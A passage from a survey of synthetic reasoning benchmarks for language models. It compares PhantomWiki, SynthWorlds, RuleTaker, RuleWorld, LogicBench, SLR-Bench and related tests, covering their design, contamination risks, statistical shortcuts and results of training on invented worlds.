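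If a test uses a single order, the average over all unstated pairs is of little use. With the ten towers, the tester should separately report results for the 21 unstated pairs that don't include A or J, broken down by distance. Eleven of the 21 are at distance two or three, and only one (B and I) is at distance seven, so measuring a trend across distances requires many invented orders. The tester should also present the premises in random order and use "taller" and "shorter" equally often.

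A tester could also distinguish chaining from ranking by joining two orders. Suppose a model learns two unrelated height orders, A to E and F to J, with scores in each running from 2 for the tallest to −2 for the shortest. It then learns that E is taller than F. Chaining immediately gives the right answer, that C is taller than G. Ranking gives the wrong answer, because C still has a score of 0 and G a score of 1, until further training moves all of A to E above F to J.

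## Invented worlds supplied at test time

Most of PhantomWiki's questions are about relatives and friends, and these are hard to answer by ranking. Gong and colleagues give the model articles that contain every premise, so it only has to find the relevant facts and combine them.

### Generating a world

The program builds family trees one person at a time. It picks someone and adds a parent or a child, within limits such as a maximum number of children, until the world is as large as the tester wants. It then makes each pair of people friends with a fixed probability. It gives each person a name, a date of birth that fits the family tree, one of over 300 jobs and one of over 600 hobbies. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, which allows 2¹²²⁵ different friendship networks, so two tests will almost certainly use different worlds. Generating 100 people with their articles and questions takes about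 a second on ordinary processors, and generating a million takes just under four hours.

The articles consist of template sentences such as "The job of David is a farmer." Gong and colleagues also tried having Llama 3.3 70B write the articles, but it introduced factual errors, which would have made some answer keys wrong. Gu and colleagues object that such simple templates limit how well a test can probe reasoning in realistic settings.

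The questions come from a grammar, which is a set of replacement rules. A simplified version has three:

```
question → Who is [person]?
[person] → the [relation] of [person]
[person] → [name]
```

The program keeps replacing the brackets until none are left. Applying the second rule three times and then the third can produce "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?" Other rules add descriptions, such as "the person whose hobby is birdwatching", and questions about how many relatives someone has.

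For each question, the program also writes a matching Prolog query. To find the nephew of the friend of the birdwatcher, Prolog looks up the birdwatcher, that person's friends, the friends' siblings and the siblings' sons. It returns everyone who fits, and the model has to list them all. The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's answers that are correct) with recall R (the share of the correct answers that the model gives):

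F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that names two of someone's four nephews and nobody else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 67%.

### Longer chains and larger worlds

Gong and colleagues tested four models, all now old, on 500 questions per world. They either put every article in the prompt, retrieved the four articles most similar to the question, or let the model search repeatedly as it reasoned. The table shows GPT-4o's F1 scores.

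| Method | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles in the prompt | 27% | 17% | Too long |
| All articles, plus examples of step-by-step reasoning | 51% | 41% | Too long |
| One retrieval | 21% | 14% | 10% |
| One retrieval, plus examples | 14% | 7% | 7% |
| Repeated searches | 39% | 37% | 37% |

A single retrieval fails because the question doesn't name the entity that links its subject to the answer. For "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?", the retriever can find David's article, but finding the friend's article requires a name that appears in David's. Scores with a single retrieval were close to zero on questions that took five or more steps. A model that searches repeatedly can read David's article, find the friend's name and search for it. GPT-4o's score with repeated searches hardly changed when the invented world grew a hundredfold.

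With all the articles in the prompt, models got nearly everything right on the easiest questions and almost nothing right at about 15 steps. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle with long chains of reasoning. But scores would fall with length even if every step were equally easy. A model that got each step right 90% of the time would complete only 21% of 15-step chains. Questions that need more steps also tend to have more correct answers, and an incomplete list lowers the score, so Gong and colleagues plotted questions with a single answer separately as well.

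DeepSeek-R1-32B, the only one of the four trained specifically to reason at length, scored 52% in the smallest world with examples, but 20% in the world of 500 people. With repeated searches it scored about 5%, which Gong and colleagues attribute to poor use of the search tools. Their limit of 4,096 tokens per reply may also have cut off some of its reasoning.

### The real world under other names

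A low score in PhantomWiki doesn't show whether a model would have done better with familiar people and places, which is what the paired worlds of SynthWorlds measure. Gu and colleagues made the two versions in four steps:

1. Select a densely connected set of facts from Wikidata.
2. Rename the people, places and organisations, keeping names that belong together consistent, and move every date by 39 years.
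3. Have a language model write an article about each entity from the renamed facts.
4. Put the real names and dates back to produce the second version.

They wrote the invented version first because a model writing about Austria may add things it knows about Vienna, but it knows nothing about a country with an invented name. They left out figures such as heights because a height of 8,848 metres would identify a mountain as Everest. They also told a model that each article described a real entity in disguise, asked it to guess which one, and removed every article whose entity it guessed correctly. The whole process cost $372 in model fees, about half of it for this check.

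Each version has more than 6,000 articles and 1,200 questions of two to four hops. Gu and colleagues call the difference in score the knowledge advantage gap:

KA = P_real − P_invented

The table gives F1 scores for GPT-5-mini, and its last column gives the gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash. F1 here measures how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the answer key.

| What the model could use | Real names | Invented names | Gap | Gap for Gemini |
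|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| One retrieval | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 |
| Retrieval between reasoning steps | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Ten documents, including all the relevant ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −4.9 |

The first row confirms that memory is useless in the invented world. A single retrieval helped in both worlds but helped more with real names, which widened the gap. This is partly because the retriever, which itself relies on a language model, found 56% of the relevant documents in the real world and only 45% in the invented one. Gu and colleagues conclude that retrieval quality is a main cause of the gap.

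Retrieval probably isn't the only cause of the gap. When GPT-5-mini alternated between retrieval and reasoning, it found 59% of the relevant documents in the real world and 52% in the invented one, yet its scores still differed by 16 points. If a document is missing, a model may be able to supply the fact from memory, but only in the real world. GPT-5-mini can answer about a fifth of the questions from memory alone, so it can presumably fill in a single missing fact much more often.

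When models had every relevant document, the advantage of real names disappeared. GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher with invented names, by a margin small enough to be chance, but two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, scored 9 to 10 points higher with them. Gu and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge interferes with models' use of the text. For example, the real version says that the settlement of Mumbai began in 1507, although people lived there long before. A model that relied on stored knowledge would contradict the answer key, but it has no stored knowledge that conflicts with the renamed city's date of 1546. So prior knowledge seems to help on these questions mainly by making up for missing documents.

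It was more useful in a second task, in which the model had to get from one page to another by following links, in at most 30 steps. When GPT-5-mini saw only the links, it reached the target 51% of the time with real names and 20% with invented ones. Showing it the text of each page raised these figures to 52% and 31%. A model looking for Brussels can choose a link to Ghent because it knows that both are in Belgium, even if no page it has visited mentions this. In 48% of its steps with real names and only links visible, GPT-5-mini mentioned something that no visited page contained.

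### Training on invented facts

If combining facts is a skill separate from knowing them, a model should be able to practise it on invented facts and then do better on real ones. Morishita, Morio and colleagues tried this with 100,000 computer-generated proofs in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (2024). Their program chains up to eight deductions, using about 50 rules of logic, and fills them with random content from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words. They argue that a model trained only on statements about familiar things might not learn that a rule holds whatever the statements are about. The proofs also come with misleading extra facts, which may, for example, supply only one of the two conditions a conclusion requires.

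After this training, Llama 3.1 70B's average score rose from 57.4 to 66.1 on logic tests, from 60.0 to 63.3 on mathematics and from 46.2 to 52.4 on coding. For the smaller 8B model, cutting the training vocabulary to 100 words left the logic score at 52.2, while removing the misleading facts lowered it to 49.9. Learning when a conclusion doesn't follow therefore seems to have mattered more for logic than seeing a wide variety of unfamiliar statements.

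Training on invented facts with an ordinary method made models worse overall, presumably because those facts displaced real ones. Morishita and colleagues avoided this with a method that keeps the weights close to their original values.

In March 2026, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning instead, so the models never had to reproduce an invented text. They drew on four generators: PhantomWiki, arithmetic word problems (GSM-∞), puzzles about how two relatives are related, and puzzles about who is lying. For PhantomWiki, the prompt held all the articles about a world of 25 people. The model attempts each question several times, and a program scores only the final answers. Attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, then gets an "advantage" of

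Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of all the rewards) / (their standard deviation)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all the attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A generator is useful because it can supply questions of every difficulty.

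The researchers then tested the models on questions about real facts, with the relevant paragraphs and some irrelevant ones in the prompt. PhantomWiki training raised the scores of Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, by 56% to 131%. The invented facts could not have helped with these questions, so the model must have learned something more general.

The model may have learned several things, including how to present an answer. Kabra and colleagues checked this by rewarding models only for using the right format. That alone raised Qwen2.5 1.5B from 2% to 43% on HotpotQA, a collection of two-hop questions based on Wikipedia, but had little effect on Qwen3 0.6B. They conclude that the Qwen3 models improved entirely because they got better at combining facts, but this is doubtful for Qwen3 1.7B. Its score rose from 59% to 64% with format training and to 67% with the arithmetic problems, so format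 could account for most of that gain.

The gains from the arithmetic problems and the puzzles about liars are also surprising, since neither involves documents. These tasks may teach something broader than combining facts, such as working through a problem to the end before answering. However, as training progressed, the models' written reasoning contained more of the correct intermediate answers, which would be expected if they were getting better at combining facts. The models could answer some of the questions before training, so training may have made an existing skill more reliable instead of creating a new one. Two larger models, which started with higher scores, gained less consistently, though memory limits had forced the researchers to use poorer training settings for them.

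### From reading to searching

In September 2026, some of the same researchers took the articles out of the prompt and trained models to search for them instead. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to search a PhantomWiki world of 1,000 people, using about 55,000 questions of up to seven hops. Each search returned three articles. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of real questions, answerable from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows the F1 scores of Qwen2.5 3B on six tests, from one of the two training runs for each method.

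| Test | Before training | Trained on invented worlds | Trained on real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.1 | 61.5 | 65.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 30.3 | 56.0 | 62.5 |
| MuSiQue | 21.9 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 17.7 | 35.9 | 37.6 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 9.9 | 34.8 | 25.1 |
| FRAMES | 12.6 | 27.6 | 21.3 |

The first three tests use the same copy of Wikipedia as the real training questions, which gives the model in the last column an advantage. Kabra and colleagues say that invented worlds are better preparation for the other three. In this run, they were better for SynthWorlds with invented names and for FRAMES, which has questions of up to 15 hops about real articles from 2023. The two methods did about equally well on SynthWorlds with real names.

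Averaged over both runs, training on invented worlds reduced this model's knowledge advantage gap from 8 points to almost zero, while training on real questions widened it to 11. This is probably because the model is never rewarded for relying on memory in an invented world, so it learns to rely on what it finds. The effect varied by model. The gap also vanished for Qwen2.5 7B, but it fell only from 4.8 to 3.8 for Llama 3.2 3B and rose from 7.0 to 8.4 for Phi-4-mini.

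In both training studies the model could read the premises, either in the prompt or by searching, so the gains are in finding and combining facts in text. They don't show that practice would help a model combine facts stored in its weights, and the gap that Lampinen and colleagues found between prompting and fine-tuning on the same facts is a reason to doubt it. A high score in PhantomWiki is also little evidence that a model could answer the question about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize without writing out its steps.

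### When a model has practised on the generator

PhantomWiki guards against contamination mainly by generating a new world for every test. Gong and colleagues left testing this defence to later work, and the training studies now provide much of the evidence. The models in *PhantomEnvironments* did as well in a new world of 1,000 people as in the one they had trained on, and only slightly worse in a world of 10,000. This is good evidence that they had learned a method rather than a list of facts. But it also means that models that have practised on the generator, which is public, keep that advantage in a new world.

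A model that has practised has learned how the articles are worded, which relations can occur and how to break "nephew" down into a sibling and a son. It could also learn statistical quirks that recur in every world. Kabra, Selvam and colleagues found that PhantomWiki's original question generator too often selected answers from the edge of the network, such as people with few friends. They corrected this for their own study, but a model trained on the original version could use the pattern to improve its guesses.

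Practice on problems from the arithmetic generator can raise a model's score substantially without improving its reasoning elsewhere. Kabra, Yin and colleagues also trained two models to imitate the generator's worked solutions, then tested them on new problems from the same generator and on HotpotQA.

| | New arithmetic problems | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B before training | 2% | 36% |
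| After imitating solutions | 77% | 40% |
| After reinforcement learning | 65% | 48% |
| Qwen3 1.7B before training | 14% | 59% |
| After imitating solutions | 77% | 58% |
| After reinforcement learning | 85% | 67% |

After imitation, both models could solve new arithmetic problems, but the ability hardly carried over to other questions. The arithmetic scores alone would therefore suggest that imitation had changed the models more than it had. Similarly, Morishita and colleagues did not evaluate models on the collections they had trained on, because models often overfit to superficial cues in them.

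Training on generated questions can also teach a habit that hurts performance on real ones. In one version of the search training, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues added details such as a person's job or date of birth to the questions. These details were so distinctive that searching for the whole question often found the right article immediately. Models trained this way also searched for the whole question when given real ones. Asked which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte", one of them searched for the full question, rephrased it several times and answered "Too Late for Goodbyes". A model trained without the extra details first found that the performer was Julian Lennon, then searched for the song McCartney had written for him, and correctly answered "Hey Jude".

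A tester has to change more than the names and facts to guard against models that have practiced on the generator. New relations, new wording and a different way of choosing questions would all help, if the tester keeps them private until the test. Reporting scores on real questions as well would also help, since a large gain on the generator's questions with little gain elsewhere is a warning sign of such practice.

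## Comparison with other synthetic reasoning tests

PhantomWiki supplies all the facts a model needs, but not the rule that a nephew is a sibling's son. Like most of the tests described so far, it relies on the model having already learned the inference rule. Other computer-generated tests supply the rules too, or leave the model to work them out. Researchers can use them to answer some questions that tests of unstated facts can't, and research on them has found a weakness that affects every test generator.

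### Stated rules and near-perfect scores

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker, a test in which each problem has up to 16 facts and nine rules in simple English. In one example, the facts include "Bob is big", and the rules include "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". The question is whether Bob is green, and the answer is yes. Facts and rules change from problem to problem, so a model can't recall the answer.

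Clark and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on such problems, and it answered 99% of new ones correctly, including those that took five steps. A version trained on problems of up to three steps got 98% of five-step problems right. But a version trained only on questions about stated facts got about 11% of them right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It had presumably learned to call a statement true only if the prompt contained it, so it rejected facts that had to be derived and accepted their denials. Clark and colleagues left open whether the successful models were reasoning.

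Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found reasons for doubt in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They used two methods to generate problems in a similar format, with up to 120 rules such as "If smart, evil". The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random, then works out whether a statement follows. The "answers first" method randomly decides which statements are true, then picks facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce any problem in the format. The table shows the accuracy of BERT models trained on problems from one method and tested on new problems from each.

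| Trained on | Tested on | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Training on both kinds together produced high scores on both, but accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55% when the problems came from a slightly altered version of the answers-first method. Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT was large enough for the task by setting its weights by hand to solve every problem of up to ten steps.

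Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to statistical cues in the problems, such as the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so statements are more likely to be true in problems with more rules. In the rules-first set, the statement was true in 50% of problems with 38 rules and 93% of problems with 80. The strength of such cues depends on how a program samples its problems, so a model that relies on them can do very well on one sample and badly on another. When they balanced true and false answers for each number of rules up to 80 and retrained BERT, its accuracy on six-step answers-first problems rose from 57% to 68%.

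Removing every cue is impractical. Suppose that the statement is true in a share p of the problems with some feature, where p is more than half. To balance them, the tester keeps all the false ones and an equal number of true ones, which is a share 2(1 − p) of the total. The program therefore has to generate

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems as the tester keeps. For rules-first problems with 15 facts, p is 0.908 and k is about 5. Among those whose rules also have a certain average length, p is 0.975 and k is 20. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well raises p to 0.991 and k to about 56. A complete clean-up would have to deal with every such combination of features, including ones nobody has thought of.

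Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. That conclusion may be too strong, since the rules-first model got 99% of the two-step problems right in both samples and had evidently learned something general about short chains. But a high score on new problems from the same program couldn't have shown how far that ability extended.

The same problem can arise in tests of unstated facts. Two people with long Wikidata entries are more likely to have won the same prize than two obscure people, so fame is a clue that the answer is "yes". Drowzee also asks the opposite question about the same pair, which removes this clue but creates another, because the negated version always has the answer "no". The danger is greatest for models trained on the generator's problems. Testers can check such models on problems sampled in a different way, and can measure how well a simple program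 does when given only the cues, such as the number of rules.

### Many rules, or only one

RuleTaker's nine rules are easy to search through. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the right rules among many. Its collection, RuleWorld, has 4.94 million rules, which are deliberately absurd so that ordinary knowledge doesn't help. For example, one rule is that anyone who is happy will go to the forest, and another is that entering a forest sets a person on fire. A two-hop question could therefore be "Ann is happy. What happens to her in the end?"

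The table shows results from August 2026, with 1,000 rules in the prompt, written in ordinary English.

| | One rule | Several independent rules | Two to four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 76% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 90% | 72% | 38% |

The questions in the middle column need up to eight rules, so the number of rules can't explain why chains are so much harder. In a chain, the model needs the result of each step to find the next rule, and an early mistake makes every later step wrong. When Yu and colleagues removed all the irrelevant rules, three models, including GPT-5.1, averaged between 74% and 90%. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the rules, but some is in applying them.

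GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-5.1 on single-rule questions, yet it scored 98% when the rules were in logical notation. Grading required an exact match with the answer key, so differences in wording may have contributed to its lower score.

Each question in *LogicBench* (Parmar et al., 2024), by contrast, needs only one inference, but the questions cover 25 patterns of reasoning. *LogicBench* used GPT-3.5 to turn logical formulas into short stories. In one, Liam knows that if he finishes work early he will order pizza, but that day he decides against pizza. According to the answer key, he didn't finish early. This pattern, inferring "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q", is called modus tollens.

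GPT-4's accuracy on questions of this type was only 59% for "yes" and 55% for "no", barely better than guessing. The storytelling may partly explain this. In the original formula, Liam won't order pizza, but a reader of the story could reasonably conclude that he finished early and changed his mind. GPT-4 scored higher, 77%, on a multiple-choice version, but that version has a shortcut, because two of the three wrong options about Liam's evening concern Sarah and Rebecca, who aren't in the story.

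LogicBench's answer key looks least reliable for rules with exceptions, such as "heavy blocks are normally on the table". On multiple-choice questions about such rules, three graduate students averaged 62% and GPT-4 scored 69%. LogicBench is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how a language model can introduce errors into a valid problem by rewriting it.

### Discovering the rule and showing the steps

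In SLR-Bench, the model has to find the rule itself. Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, show a model some eastbound and westbound trains and ask for a Prolog rule that tells them apart. In the simplest example, two trains have one red car each. The eastbound train's car is long and the westbound train's is short, and the hidden rule is that a train is eastbound if it has a long car. The hardest problems have 24 to 32 trains and hidden rules with four or five conditions.

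A program runs the model's rule on the trains and accepts any rule that sorts them all correctly. This is fair because more than one rule can fit a few examples. In the simplest example, "has no short car" works just as well. However, the model has already seen these trains, so as Helff and colleagues describe the check, a rule that just listed the eastbound trains by name would pass. Testing the rule on new trains would prevent this.

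OpenAI's o3, the best model Helff and colleagues tested, solved 99% of the problems in the basic tier and 45% in the hard tier. GPT-4o solved 93% of the basic problems and none of the hard ones. Of all the problems, o3 wrote a valid Prolog rule for only 80% and solved about 78%. Nearly all of its valid rules were therefore correct, and most of its failures were missing or malformed answers, which Helff and colleagues note can result from very long outputs. Its 45% score in the hard tier probably reflects its ability to finish an answer more than its ability to find a rule.

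A right answer can also hide faulty steps. To try to detect these, *LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores the steps separately. Its problems combine logic with arithmetic, using words chosen at random. In one of its rules, if something has a "rental" value of −9, its "monthly" value is the smaller of its "deep" value and five times its "interstate" value. If "deep" is 7 and "interstate" is 2, "monthly" is the smaller of 7 and 10, which is 7, and another rule may use that number. A model that miscalculated 5 × 2 as 12 would still get 7, but would lose marks for the step.

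GPT-5 mini got 94% of the answers right but only 80% of the steps on the harder of the ordinary problem sets, and 55% of the answers and 23% of the steps on an extremely hard set. Liu and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that models have trouble presenting sound reasoning. But they score a summary that the model writes at the end, after another model has converted it into a standard form. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model, got 65% of the answers right and under 5% of the steps on the easiest problems. It is much more likely to have written poor summaries than to have guessed so many numerical answers correctly.

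The generator can also create steps that don't affect the answer. One of the sample rules multiplies an earlier value by zero, so a model can skip the work leading to that value. A generator can catch this by changing each premise in turn and checking whether the answer changes.

### Disguised puzzles and questions written by a model

Some testers disguise existing problems to prevent recall. In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) used two famous logic puzzles, Einstein's puzzle and the Zebra puzzle, whose solutions are widely available online. The solver fills in a five-by-five grid from clues such as "The dog owner drinks coffee". Beyer and Reed replaced whole categories, for instance drinks with hobbies, without changing the logic.

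GPT-4o filled in the original Einstein grid almost perfectly, but with all five categories replaced it got only about 20% of the cells right, the same as random placement would. DeepSeek-R1, the newest model in the study, still scored high with up to two categories replaced but did worse with more. Recall is a likely explanation, because the SynthWorlds results suggest that unfamiliar names don't in themselves make reasoning harder. However, most of the models did better on the Zebra puzzle when Beyer and Reed reworded the clues than on the version found online, so they weren't simply reciting a memorised text.

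Linguistics olympiad problems, in which contestants work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences, can be disguised too. Respelling the language consistently would keep the problem the same but make it harder for a model to use anything it had read about that language.

Disguising a question preserves its logic, so the original answer key still applies. There is no such guarantee when a language model writes new questions. To build its benchmark, *STRESSEVAL* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 4,100 existing questions and collected 449 that it got wrong. GPT-5.2 then diagnosed each failure and wrote 1,929 new questions that posed the same difficulties. For example, if it had failed to say which of two plans was cheaper per month because one price was monthly and the other yearly, the new question would mix monthly and yearly prices for invented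 plans. If it had failed because it lacked a fact, the new questions depended on that fact.

People who checked a sample judged 98.5% of the questions answerable. For questions about missing facts, however, "answerable" meant only that a solver needed the fact, not that the answer was true. If the original answer key was wrong, a correct answer from GPT-5.2 counted as a failure, and the new questions based on that key repeated the error.

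Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 46%. GPT-5.2 scored 34%, barely above the much older Llama 3.1 70B at 32%. GPT-5.2 was at a disadvantage because Chen and colleagues built the test from its mistakes, but this doesn't explain why other scores are so close. When the text contained everything needed for the answer, Gemini 3 Pro got 28% right and Llama 3.1 8B got 20%. Their reasoning abilities differ far more than that, so strict grading or wrong answer keys probably held the scores down. The questions about tables separated the models better, with scores from 42% to 81%.

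### The designs side by side

| Test | What guarantees the answer | Stored knowledge needed? | Remaining shortcuts | How difficulty rises | Can steps be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-generated questions on unstated facts | The derivation, if the facts are true and the rule fits | Yes, unless the prompt supplies the facts | Word association, guessing, ranking | More hops | Yes, against the known chain |
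| RuleTaker, RuleWorld | The derivation from stated facts and rules | No | Cues such as the number of rules | More steps, more irrelevant rules | Yes, against the proof |
| LogicBench | A valid logical form, if the story preserves it | Little | Wrong options about other people | Longer forms, negation | There is only one step |
| SLR-Bench | A program that runs the model's rule | No | Listing the examples by name | More trains, longer rules | No, only the final rule |
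| LogiNumSynth | Calculation from stated facts and rules | No | Steps that don't affect the answer | More steps, harder arithmetic | Yes, if the model's summary is accurate |
| Disguised puzzles | The unchanged logic of the original | No | Recognising the structure | Larger grids, vaguer clues | Partly, one cell at a time |
| StressEval | The judgement of a language model | For nearly half the questions | Matching the source's wording | Repeating a known failure | Partly, for questions with invented facts |

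Current models have saturated the easier versions of several of these tests. By 2025, o3 and GPT-5 mini were answering more than 90% of questions correctly on SLR-Bench's two lower tiers and LogiNumSynth's ordinary sets. Detkov and colleagues found that some open models have also saturated two-hop questions about invented facts given in the prompt. Models are also close to saturating the RuleWorld questions that require applying a single rule, apart from the odd scores already mentioned.

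Chains in RuleWorld still separate strong models, with a gap of 17 percentage points between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. So do questions about real facts when the model must answer immediately, as the results for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 showed. Newer models have since overtaken all of these and may score higher. The low scores on the hardest parts of SLR-Bench and LogiNumSynth date from 2025, so they don't show what is difficult for current models.

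### Which test suits which question

Questions on unstated facts are the best way to test whether a model can combine things it learned in training. Most alternatives put all the premises in the prompt. StressEval's missing-fact questions draw on stored knowledge, but they start from facts that GPT-5.2 didn't know, so a wrong answer usually reveals little about how a model combines the facts it has.

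RuleWorld is closer to the real task if the model will have to follow a long policy manual, because most of that task is finding the relevant rule. LogiNumSynth suits uses such as tax calculations, where a wrong intermediate figure matters even if the total happens to be right. Of the three, only SLR-Bench shows whether a model can find a pattern in data without having it explained, and only if the tester tries the proposed rule on new examples.

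LogicBench's patterns are useful for locating a specific weakness, such as trouble with negation, but its plainly worded questions are safer to use than its stories. A developer who already knows of a weakness can use StressEval's method to get more examples of it to work on. The method is a poor way to rank models because its questions come from one model's mistakes.

Disguising the problems in a published test is the easiest way to check whether a model's high score comes from recall, since the tester can reuse the answer key. RuleTaker's format is still useful for testing a model that has been trained on a generator's problems, because a program can switch between Zhang and colleagues' two ways of sampling problems and still prove every answer.
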